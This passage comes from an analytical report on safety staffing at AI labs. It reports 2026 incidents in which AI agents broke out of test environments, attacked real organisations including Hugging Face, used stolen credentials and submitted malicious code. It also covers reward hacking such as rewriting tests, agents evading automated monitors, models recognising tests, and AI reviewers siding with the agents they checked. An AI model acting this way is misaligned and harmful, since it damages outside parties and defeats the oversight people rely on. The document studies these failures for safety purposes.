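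Successful salespeople bring in more customers, who create more work for the people who review flags and investigate misuse. A lab that hires quickly in sales and slowly in safeguards will raise its reviewers' utilisation, even if it cuts no safety jobs. The job postings show rapid growth in sales hiring, but not whether safeguards hiring kept up.

A good safety record may make hiring easier. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which he says almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that other companies could get a false impression of what attracts recruits, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice whatever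 their real reasons.

### Teams that OpenAI closed or split up

A company can reorganize its safety staff without changing how many it employs. OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams several times. It disbanded its Superalignment team and later its Mission Alignment team, and in August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the risk.

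*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the Financial Times' account and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

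The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Both describe senior staff with responsibility for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether these people are still a team. Reliability depends more on whether they still work together and whether somebody looks at all of a model's risks at once. Constantin writes that no single team now looks at all the risks. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain could, if she has the time and enough staff of her own.

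A team of 12 people who all work with each other has 66 working pairs. If the company divides them by subject into three groups of four, only 18 of those pairs still work together. They spend less time coordinating, which is an improvement if the subjects are separate. The arrangement is riskier when a danger involves several subjects. For example, a model might be unable to design a dangerous virus but able to break into a laboratory's computers and steal the design. The biology group and the cybersecurity group could each reasonably conclude that their part of the risk was small.

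Constantin emphasises that the reported change came only weeks after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The change therefore can't have caused the attack. It could still affect how well OpenAI learns from the attack, depending on whether the people who understood the team's earlier assessments are still working on the same problems.

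### Resignations, dismissals and transfers

Several people who worked on safety or criticised their company's approach to it left AI labs in 2026, and some said publicly that they were leaving in protest. Two did so in the same week in February, according to Scripps News. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the company's reported plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought would reward it for making users more dependent. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was "in peril" and suggested that the company struggled to live up to its values.

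More resignations followed. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz calls Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, the most famous person to quit. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned in October because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough.

These people had first-hand knowledge of how their employers made decisions, so their complaints deserve weight. They are also a self-selected group, because satisfied employees rarely write essays about their company's safety work. Former staff told reporters that they had seldom seen a lab hold back a model over safety, but Olson's column reported this months before Anthropic delayed training its next model.

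OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in the week that Robinson resigned. Mowshowitz says the company felt forced to do it, which doesn't sound like cost-cutting. But a dismissal can damage a team more than a resignation, because it often leaves no time for a handover. Colleagues may also become more reluctant to raise concerns if they think doing so contributed to the dismissal.

When Anthropic transfers an engineer from training to security, or OpenAI assigns a biologist to another team, the company keeps that person's knowledge, and their old team can still ask them for help. Even a move to a competitor can help the industry, since the expertise goes to another lab.

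A retention rate cannot be calculated from these stories, because it requires the number of people who stayed as well as the number who left. If a group of 119 safety staff had annual turnover of 10 per cent, about 12 people would leave each year, most of them without news coverage. Three famous resignations could therefore come from a team with excellent retention or from one losing a third of its members every year. The seniority of those who left still matters, because Sharma and Robinson led work that other people depended on.

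At Anthropic, rapid growth probably reduces staff experience more than resignations do. According to Palazzolo's figures, its staff grew from roughly 300 in December 2023 to around 3,000 in May 2026, or about 2.6-fold each year if growth was steady. By the formula in the section on turnover, about 61 per cent of employees in May 2026 would have been there for less than a year even if nobody had ever left. If 10 per cent of staff left each year, the figure would be 65 per cent. The safety teams may have grown more slowly than the rest of the company, in which case their staff would be more experienced but each person would have more work.

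## Staffing and review capacity in the AI incidents of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. A training environment is a task with an automatic score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many of these tasks and learns to repeat whatever scores well. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model that earns points for every test its code passes might learn to rewrite the tests.

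Anthropic later suspected that flawed environments had contributed to incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI had a larger incident the same summer, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies have published long accounts of what went wrong, though each was investigating itself.

### Anthropic's review backlog

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that the company had already automated much of the checking. The company started building monitors after Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in training. By 2026 its software reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person still had to decide what to do about each flag. Reward hacks and faulty settings began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In the queue described earlier, this corresponds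 to utilisation above 100 per cent, where the backlog keeps growing.

Anthropic showed other signs of strain. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company traced the accidental training to several wrong settings and, while investigating, found other problems in code that had become messy over time. This resembles the slow erosion that Repenning and Sterman described, although Anthropic doesn't say it had cut maintenance to produce more environments.

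Human reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. People often make this mistake when they are overloaded, but also when they have plenty of time and vague instructions. Anthropic doesn't report the number of flags per reviewer or the share of dismissals that were wrong, so its account doesn't show whether workload or unclear instructions caused the errors. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. That should reduce mistakes, but reviewers will probably take longer on each flag and close fewer of them.

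### The freeze and the reassigned engineers

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the environments' creators tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it returned to training. Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and wrong settings. Since these environments were already in use, the old review process had either approved them or never checked them.

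A freeze on new environments reduces a backlog without adding reviewers, but the backlog may return. Suppose a lab makes 100 environments a week and can review 80. After ten weeks, 200 are waiting. In a four-week freeze the team can review 320, which is enough to clear the backlog, but the queue grows by 20 a week again once production resumes. To prevent this, the lab has to review faster, make fewer environments or make them with fewer faults. Part of Anthropic's response was to prevent faults by requiring all environments to follow an agreed specification.

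Anthropic also reassigned staff in April, but mostly to a different problem. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and led a company-wide effort to catch up. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had counted at the company in March. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

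Anthropic comes closest to describing a staff shortage when it says that security had to grow with the company's infrastructure "rather than operate at a fixed capacity". The security effort began before Anthropic discovered the incidents it disclosed in July, so it wasn't a response to them. It didn't prevent all of them, because the engineers were strengthening other parts of the company.

### Tests that nobody was watching

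Anthropic pays outside firms to help test how well its models can hack. One of them, Irregular, built tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations. Neither company had checked the connections carefully enough beforehand or watched the runs as they happened.

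Anthropic generally used software to review only a sample of test transcripts after the tests, which was unlikely to find such rare events. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later examined, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1 per cent of the runs would have had a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 per cent sample would have had a 47 per cent chance.

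A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain the delay very well. Anthropic began to examine all the runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Existing staff with good software could evidently have found it months earlier if someone had asked them to look. In a letter to Anthropic, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked who, "if anyone", was responsible for reviewing the network logs (Casar, 2026). With two companies involved, each may have assumed that the other was checking.

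Haste affected the investigation. The July search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At ten minutes per transcript, that reading would have taken about 900 people a full year. The search found no other incident as serious as the first four.

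Anthropic also changed its diagnosis in September. In July it had described the incidents as mainly operational failures because it thought the models believed they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless. It blamed the earlier mistake partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

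More automated reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident. The model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to the same conclusion. More copies of these monitors would probably have made the same mistake. A different monitor, which can block actions while a test is running, caught the behaviour reliably.

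Checking network connections isn't enough either. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents. METR has eight weeks, which the two can extend, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. That information could show how busy the relevant teams were, which transcripts alone can't. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation. That report found that Anthropic's models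 were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which probably gives reviewers more to check.

### An experiment with 80 flawed environments

Anthropic deliberately trained a model similar in size to Claude Opus on flawed environments to find out how they would affect it. It used 80 real training environments that its monitors or reviewers had found to be open to reward hacking. It then put the model in simulations, based partly on the summer's incidents, where a second model generated the results of the trained model's actions.

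The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring, to give advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader, and to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this training and several public Claude models behaved better in the same cybersecurity simulations.

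If this result carries over to ordinary training, a missed review can do a lot of harm. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag about one user may let one attack continue, but the same mistake about a training environment may help change the model that every customer uses. If the model's rate of serious harm rises by only one in a million tasks and customers give it a million tasks a day, the extra failures average one a day.

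The experiment doesn't show how many missed reviews it takes to produce this effect. All 80 environments were flawed, but most environments in a normal training run are sound, and training on those may weaken the effect. A better comparison would be a model trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80, which would separate the effect of cheating from that of extra training. Simulated systems may also react differently from real ones.

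Extra reviewers would also solve only part of the problem. Suppose 1,000 of a lab's environments are flawed. Its monitors flag 900 of these, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 90. The lab then trains on 190 flawed environments, including the 100 that the monitors never flagged. If it hired enough reviewers to eliminate wrong dismissals, it would still train on those 100.

Anthropic suspected in August that its failure to remove all flawed environments had contributed to the incidents, but its September analysis gives this only limited support. The company found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. If the environments had directly rewarded the bias, one would expect it to have become more common during reinforcement learning, but it didn't. Flawed environments are a better explanation for the recklessness, because the experimental model was also willing to do harm to complete a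 task. The review backlog may therefore have contributed to the recklessness, one of the two faults Anthropic identified.

Later models do better on a related test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and most were impossible to solve without escaping it. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Better review of training environments may explain some of the improvement, but Anthropic was expanding its alignment training over the same period. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than most earlier models to suspect that it was being tested, so its behaviour outside tests may have improved less.

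### The signals that OpenAI saw

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier signs of trouble, many involving a message board that the agents had improvised inside an internal store of software packages.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
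|---|---|---|
| Around Tuesday 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued, and in early July the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the board |
| Saturday 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
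| Sunday 5 July | Evidence that someone had taken administrator control of the package store | Staff took the store offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| Sunday 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the test five and a half hours later, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The decision on 27 June is the most revealing because the responders had the information they needed to stop the test two weeks before the break-in. The monitoring tool had worked, and they had correctly identified what the agents were doing. A larger team might have spent longer on the alert or asked more colleagues for advice, but OpenAI doesn't say how busy the on-call staff were. They may have been exhausted, or they may have had a quiet day and thought the behaviour was harmless.

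Three of the four signals came at a weekend, and most of the break-in took place between Friday night and Sunday evening, San Francisco time, where OpenAI is based. This timing would fit a shortage of weekend staff, but staff saw the first signal during the working week, and nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in during the five working days after it ended. Agents also run day and night, so some of their worst behaviour will happen at weekends by chance.

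People may have been more likely than some automated checks to notice the agents' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents evaded automated checks but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI similarly found little sign that the models tried to deceive human reviewers. But people had already noticed the agents' behaviour in May and June, so more observers would have helped only if someone had then acted.

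The test also needed more checking. ExploitGym had warned that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible, and no model had solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. If an expert needed two days to check whether a task was possible, one person could have checked all 198 in under two years, and a small team in a few months. Some tasks would take much longer, since it is hard to prove that a system can't be hacked.

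OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. Like Anthropic, it created or used tasks faster than it could confirm that they worked, and both companies' models sometimes responded to broken tasks by looking for a way to cheat.

### Pausing by default

OpenAI has since changed how it handles warnings that nobody is sure about. It now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams then can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

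On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the agents were misusing the network, so they could hardly have let the test continue under this rule. The rule might also have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and agents began reading secrets stored in OpenAI's systems at 14:43. Even if the notification and the review had each taken the full 30 minutes, staff should have paused the test by about 13:03. But they would have needed to know which test to pause, and they didn't connect the alert with ExploitGym until later. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop tests more quickly.

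Under the rule, a shortage of reviewers causes more service failures than before but should cause fewer harmful ones. If 20 serious alerts arrive each day and the team can clear 15 in time, the other five lead to pauses. If the lab then cuts the team so that it can clear only 10, the number of pauses doubles. Researchers lose time and complain, whereas under the old approach the extra alerts might have stayed open unnoticed.

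Researchers who want their experiments to resume may press the reviewers to clear flags. A reviewer can avoid a pause by calling a doubtful flag a false alarm, as some of Anthropic's reviewers wrongly did. OpenAI could watch for this by having a second person check a sample of cleared flags. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

### Was a shortage of staff to blame?

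Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names too few staff as a cause when explaining why its safeguards failed. This is only weak evidence that staffing didn't matter, because a company facing questions from Congress or state prosecutors has little reason to volunteer that it employed too few people. The outside review of OpenAI's incident didn't cover the decisions that overwork might have affected, which were made in May and June. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

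A lack of monitoring is a good explanation for why the break-ins went unnoticed for so long. Before July, OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of agents that write code for its own staff, and had paid less attention to research tests. The company says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It tested those monitors on an incident it already understood, so they may do worse on a new one. Staffing could still have contributed, since people have to build monitors. But Anthropic built and deployed a live monitor for its tests within about a month of discovering its incidents, which suggests that it already had people who could do the work and had given them other priorities.

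A monitoring failure can't explain the decision of 27 June, because the alert reached people and they understood it. Unclear authority to make decisions is a more plausible explanation. On 5 July, eight days after responders had traced the alert to the message board, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know that the board existed. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join a response and who may pause a test, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had already known. Such a response requires specialists in several subjects to work together, so the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is relevant to whether the plan will succeed.

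Wrong assumptions about the threat probably mattered most, because they help to explain the other failures. Both companies treated test environments as fairly safe and ran capable hacking models there without the safeguards used on their public products. If managers believe a test can't hurt anyone outside, they have little reason to watch it live, and an on-call engineer has little reason to stop it. Extra staff would probably have gone to other work, as Anthropic's 150 engineers did. This explanation is hard to disprove, though, since almost any ignored warning looks like a wrong assumption afterwards.

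The evidence for a capacity shortage is strongest for Anthropic's training environments, where the company says work arrived faster than it could handle. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had a shortage. OpenAI could help answer this by publishing how many alerts its on-call staff received on 27 June, how many people were on duty, and how long they spent on the alert that mattered.

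## Whether the link carries over to AI labs

The evidence from hospitals, airlines, factories and software firms is a reason for an AI lab to hire more safety staff only if four things are true of the lab:

1. A shortage of people, rather than of chips, time or ideas, is what holds the safety work back.
2. More people would get more of the work done.
3. Work left undone leads to failures.
4. The methods that safety staff use actually prevent failures.

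If any one of these is false, the other three don't matter. Suppose extra reviewers check 1,000 more training environments a year, one in ten has a flaw, and the reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the flaws. The lab then trains on 80 fewer flawed environments. If the reviewers can't recognise the flaws, they could check 10,000 more environments and the lab would still train on as many flawed ones as before.

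The table gives a rough judgement for three kinds of safety work.

| | Reviewing flags and environments | Testing before release | Research on failures nobody can yet prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are people the limit? | Yes, at Anthropic in 2026 | Partly, along with chips and time | Partly, along with chips and ideas |
| Would more people do more? | Probably | Yes, for tests that someone has thought of | Only if they try different approaches |
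| Does undone work lead to failures? | Probably | Sometimes | Unknown |
| Do the methods work? | For recognisable faults | For known failures | Not yet shown |

### Reviewing flags and environments

Anthropic was still short of people to do review work after the spring backlog. The company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after discovering the July incidents. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but Anthropic said that some environments would stay paused until someone could review them by hand. Staffing wasn't the only constraint, since other environments were waiting for better monitoring software.

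Code review has become a bottleneck there too, according to The Decoder. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But the code still needs to be checked, and if each engineer's reviewing time grew as fast as the code, four hours a week would become 32.

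Extra reviewers would probably get more done, since flags are easy to divide among them and they can recognise many of the faults. For example, a reviewer who looks closely at a task that rewards a model for rewriting its own tests will see that it is broken. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed environments, and the result suggests that missing such faults can make a model dangerous.

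This work is similar enough to nursing for the hospital studies to be relevant, since items arrive one after another and someone has to attend to each. The size of the effect doesn't carry over. Nobody has measured how many more failures a lab has when each reviewer's workload rises by a tenth.

### Testing before release

A shortage of chips or time can limit testing as much as a shortage of staff, but some of the work needs people. Since its incidents, Anthropic has asked outside firms that test its less guarded models to start by having the model try to break out of the test environment, under close human supervision. It also asks them to confirm that every task has a solution, which matters because models often cheat when a task has none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent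 of impossible coding tasks.

Checking that safeguards are switched on is even simpler, but it doesn't always happen. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't run on the platforms where people give feedback on its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone with a list of every platform and a test request could probably have found the gap in a day.

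The gap also shows that leaving work undone doesn't necessarily cause a failure that anyone can count. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models on those platforms. A missing filter does harm only if someone asks for something it would have blocked. At a rate of one such request per ten million exchanges, there would have been about 13. If there were none, the lapse did no harm, and a lab that judged its staffing by its failure rate would have seen nothing wrong for eleven months.

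It is much harder to find out how a new model will behave in a situation nobody has foreseen. Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a badly configured hacking task that the model can't solve within the rules. These should help next time, but Anthropic knew what to test for only because its models had already misbehaved.

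Labs may also test models in the wrong conditions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the tests labs publish may not represent how they use the models themselves (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). More testers could fix this fairly easily by recreating the conditions in which the lab uses its models.

They would have more trouble with a model that can detect when it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one real task in 1,000. The table shows the probability that testers see this behaviour at least once, first if the model behaves the same in tests, and then if it detects nine tests out of ten and avoids the behaviour in those.

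| Tests run | Model behaves as usual | Model recognises nine tests in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A lab that doubles its testing is still likely to miss the danger if the model recognises most tests. If the lab knows how to make tests harder to recognise, it would do better to spend the money for the extra tests on that.

### Research on failures nobody can yet prevent

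Alignment researchers want models to do what people intend even when nobody can check the results. David Robinson, the safety specialist who resigned from OpenAI in October, argues that the industry hasn't managed to define alignment, let alone achieve it, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. If he is right, a lab can't work out how many people it needs for alignment because it doesn't know how much work remains.

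Research has solved some problems that nobody knew how to solve when they appeared. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took harmful actions when working on its own. At first, the company didn't know the cause or which fixes would work outside the situations it had tested. It has since changed its training and reports substantially better behaviour in later models. Having researchers was clearly worthwhile, but nobody could have predicted how many the problem would require.

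Extra researchers help most if they try different things. If ten teams each pursue a separate idea with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one works. The chance stays close to 5 per cent if all ten pursue the same idea. A lab that doubles its alignment team may therefore gain very little if the new people share the old team's assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that mistakes in alignment research may be harder to correct than mistakes in physics. Physicists have made many mistakes, but they could test their ideas, find the errors and try again. An alignment researcher who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may discover the mistake only after the lab has released the model, when it could be too late.

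They give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but that may all depend on the same assumption. To put numbers on this, suppose a lab starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has such goals, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false and the papers are worthless, the probability is about 5 per cent, or 50 times higher. Hiring people to write another ten papers of the same kind would leave it at about 5 per cent.

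The case for employing more people on this research is that even a small chance of success may be worth the money, because the possible harm is so large. That may well be a good argument, but the evidence from hospitals or factories doesn't support it.

### More agents than people can watch

An AI lab can start thousands of extra agents in minutes, whereas a hospital can't double its patients overnight because it has a fixed number of beds. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also says its researchers' use of coding agents is rising rapidly, and that they often run several sessions at once.

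If a lab has 30,000 agents running at any moment and each raises a flag that needs human review once every 100 hours, the lab gets 300 flags an hour. At ten minutes per flag, it needs 50 reviewers on duty day and night. Each person works perhaps 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so the lab has to employ 240 reviewers, with no slack. That is twice the number of safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic. If the number of agents doubles in a year, the lab has to hire another 240 reviewers, halve the rate of flags per agent or leave half the flags unread.

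People already seem to check agents less when the work is harder. The Decoder reports that on Anthropic's service for software developers, humans had some oversight of 87 per cent of the actions that models took with outside tools in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent in complex tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean that the oversight is worse, because experienced users approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt the model more often than new users do. That suggests they save their attention for signs of trouble.

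Investigating a single incident can take more reading than a team can do. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done. Reading eight hours a day, the three would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A person reading at normal speed needs about 50 hours for one million tokens. Even if every transcript had been only one million tokens long, reading them all would have taken 65,000 hours, or 12 years for a team of three.

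Doubling the team from three people to six would have made almost no difference. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, and METR says it couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without them. The agents used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. Human readers, at $150 an hour, would have cost almost $10 million.

### AI as a substitute for researchers

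If AI can do safety work as well as people can, the number of staff matters less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) for ten faults in AI models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again.

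The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

For example, a method that raised a model's honesty score from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close three quarters of the gap. The researchers combined the scores from several tests so that a method had to improve all of them to do well. They also rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

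The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had 30 proposals from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

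This comparison favours the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each fault. With so many attempts, the best score is partly luck. If the scores of 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. With four methods, roughly the number of human proposals per fault, it would be about 3 points too high. Researchers at the leading labs might also have done better than the volunteers.

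Some of the published figures make the difference look larger than it was. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent, but it compares the agents' best methods with an average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, so the best human method must have closed something like 60 to 70 per cent of the gap. Anthropic's own conclusion is more modest than its headline figures, and treats the comparison mainly as evidence for a way of working in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

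The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while each researcher was paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day. An earlier Anthropic experiment gave a similar impression. Nine agents recovered 97 per cent of the possible improvement on a safety research problem for about $18,000, while two people recovered 23 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

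Chen and colleagues also tried the agents on a much more capable model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the ten faults in a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. But the agent was trying to correct the same ten faults that the researchers measured, whereas Anthropic's full training also has to deal with faults they did not measure.

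All of this worked because somebody had already built tests for the faults. Without a test, the agents have nothing to improve, and Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures among the main problems for automated research. Agents can therefore take over much of the work on failures that researchers already understand, but people are still needed to notice new failures and find ways to measure them. Agents are least able to replace people in this research, which was already the hardest to staff.

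Agents also create work for people. Spending an hour checking each of the 1,601 methods proposed in the experiment would take one person most of a working year. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people who have to review so much AI research may feel pressure to hurry, which would recreate the overload automation was supposed to relieve.

### Reviewers that share the models' blind spots

A lab could also use AI to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues did, and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. But the agents that did the research, the monitors that approved their methods and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating were all based on Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise some kinds of cheating, all of them would have missed those kinds, so 2.4 per cent is better read as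 a minimum.

METR had a similar problem at OpenAI. Its investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The AI readers tended to adopt the agents' point of view. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first AI reader didn't make clear that this was malicious. A second then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the plan. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers agreed to the robbery.

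The AI readers made ordinary mistakes too. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to protect other agents, but wasn't confident it would have noticed such lies.

These are common-cause failures, so adding more copies of the same model would help little. Using another company's model should help, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems may share training data and methods as well as weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Better instructions also reduced METR's problems somewhat.

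Even an imperfect AI reviewer is useful if it catches mistakes that people would have missed. The Next Web reports that automated code review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's Claude website. The existing checks had missed all of these bugs. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that only powerful, aligned AI can protect against rogue agents in real time. People are too slow to stop an agent that acts within seconds, but a lab that relies on AI to do so first has to know that the AI is aligned.

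### What older industries have that AI labs lack

AI labs have no agreed way to count failures, as hospitals do for deaths. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face during tests. If the company had launched 30,000 agents in those tests, an analyst could correctly report one failure in 30,000 runs by counting the attack as a single failure, or one in 43 by counting each agent that took part. Until labs agree on a method, a lab that doubles its safety staff can't tell whether it has become more reliable, and nobody can compare it with its competitors.

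Experience also goes out of date faster at AI labs. An aircraft carrier's crew can practise with the same landing equipment for years, while a lab may replace its best model within months. Suppose a tester learns one unit of useful knowledge a month, and a tenth of what she knows goes out of date each month because the models have changed. After a year she has about 7 units, and she will never have more than 10. If only a hundredth goes out of date each month, as might be true at an old power station, she has about 11 units after a year and 45 after five.

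In this example, when someone with one year's experience replaces someone with five, the power station loses three quarters of the departing person's knowledge, but the lab loses only about a quarter. The studies of turnover may therefore overstate the harm of losing experienced testers at an AI lab. They are more relevant to knowledge that lasts, such as how the lab's software fits together or whom to call at three in the morning. Few people at the labs have much of this lasting knowledge, though. Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees.

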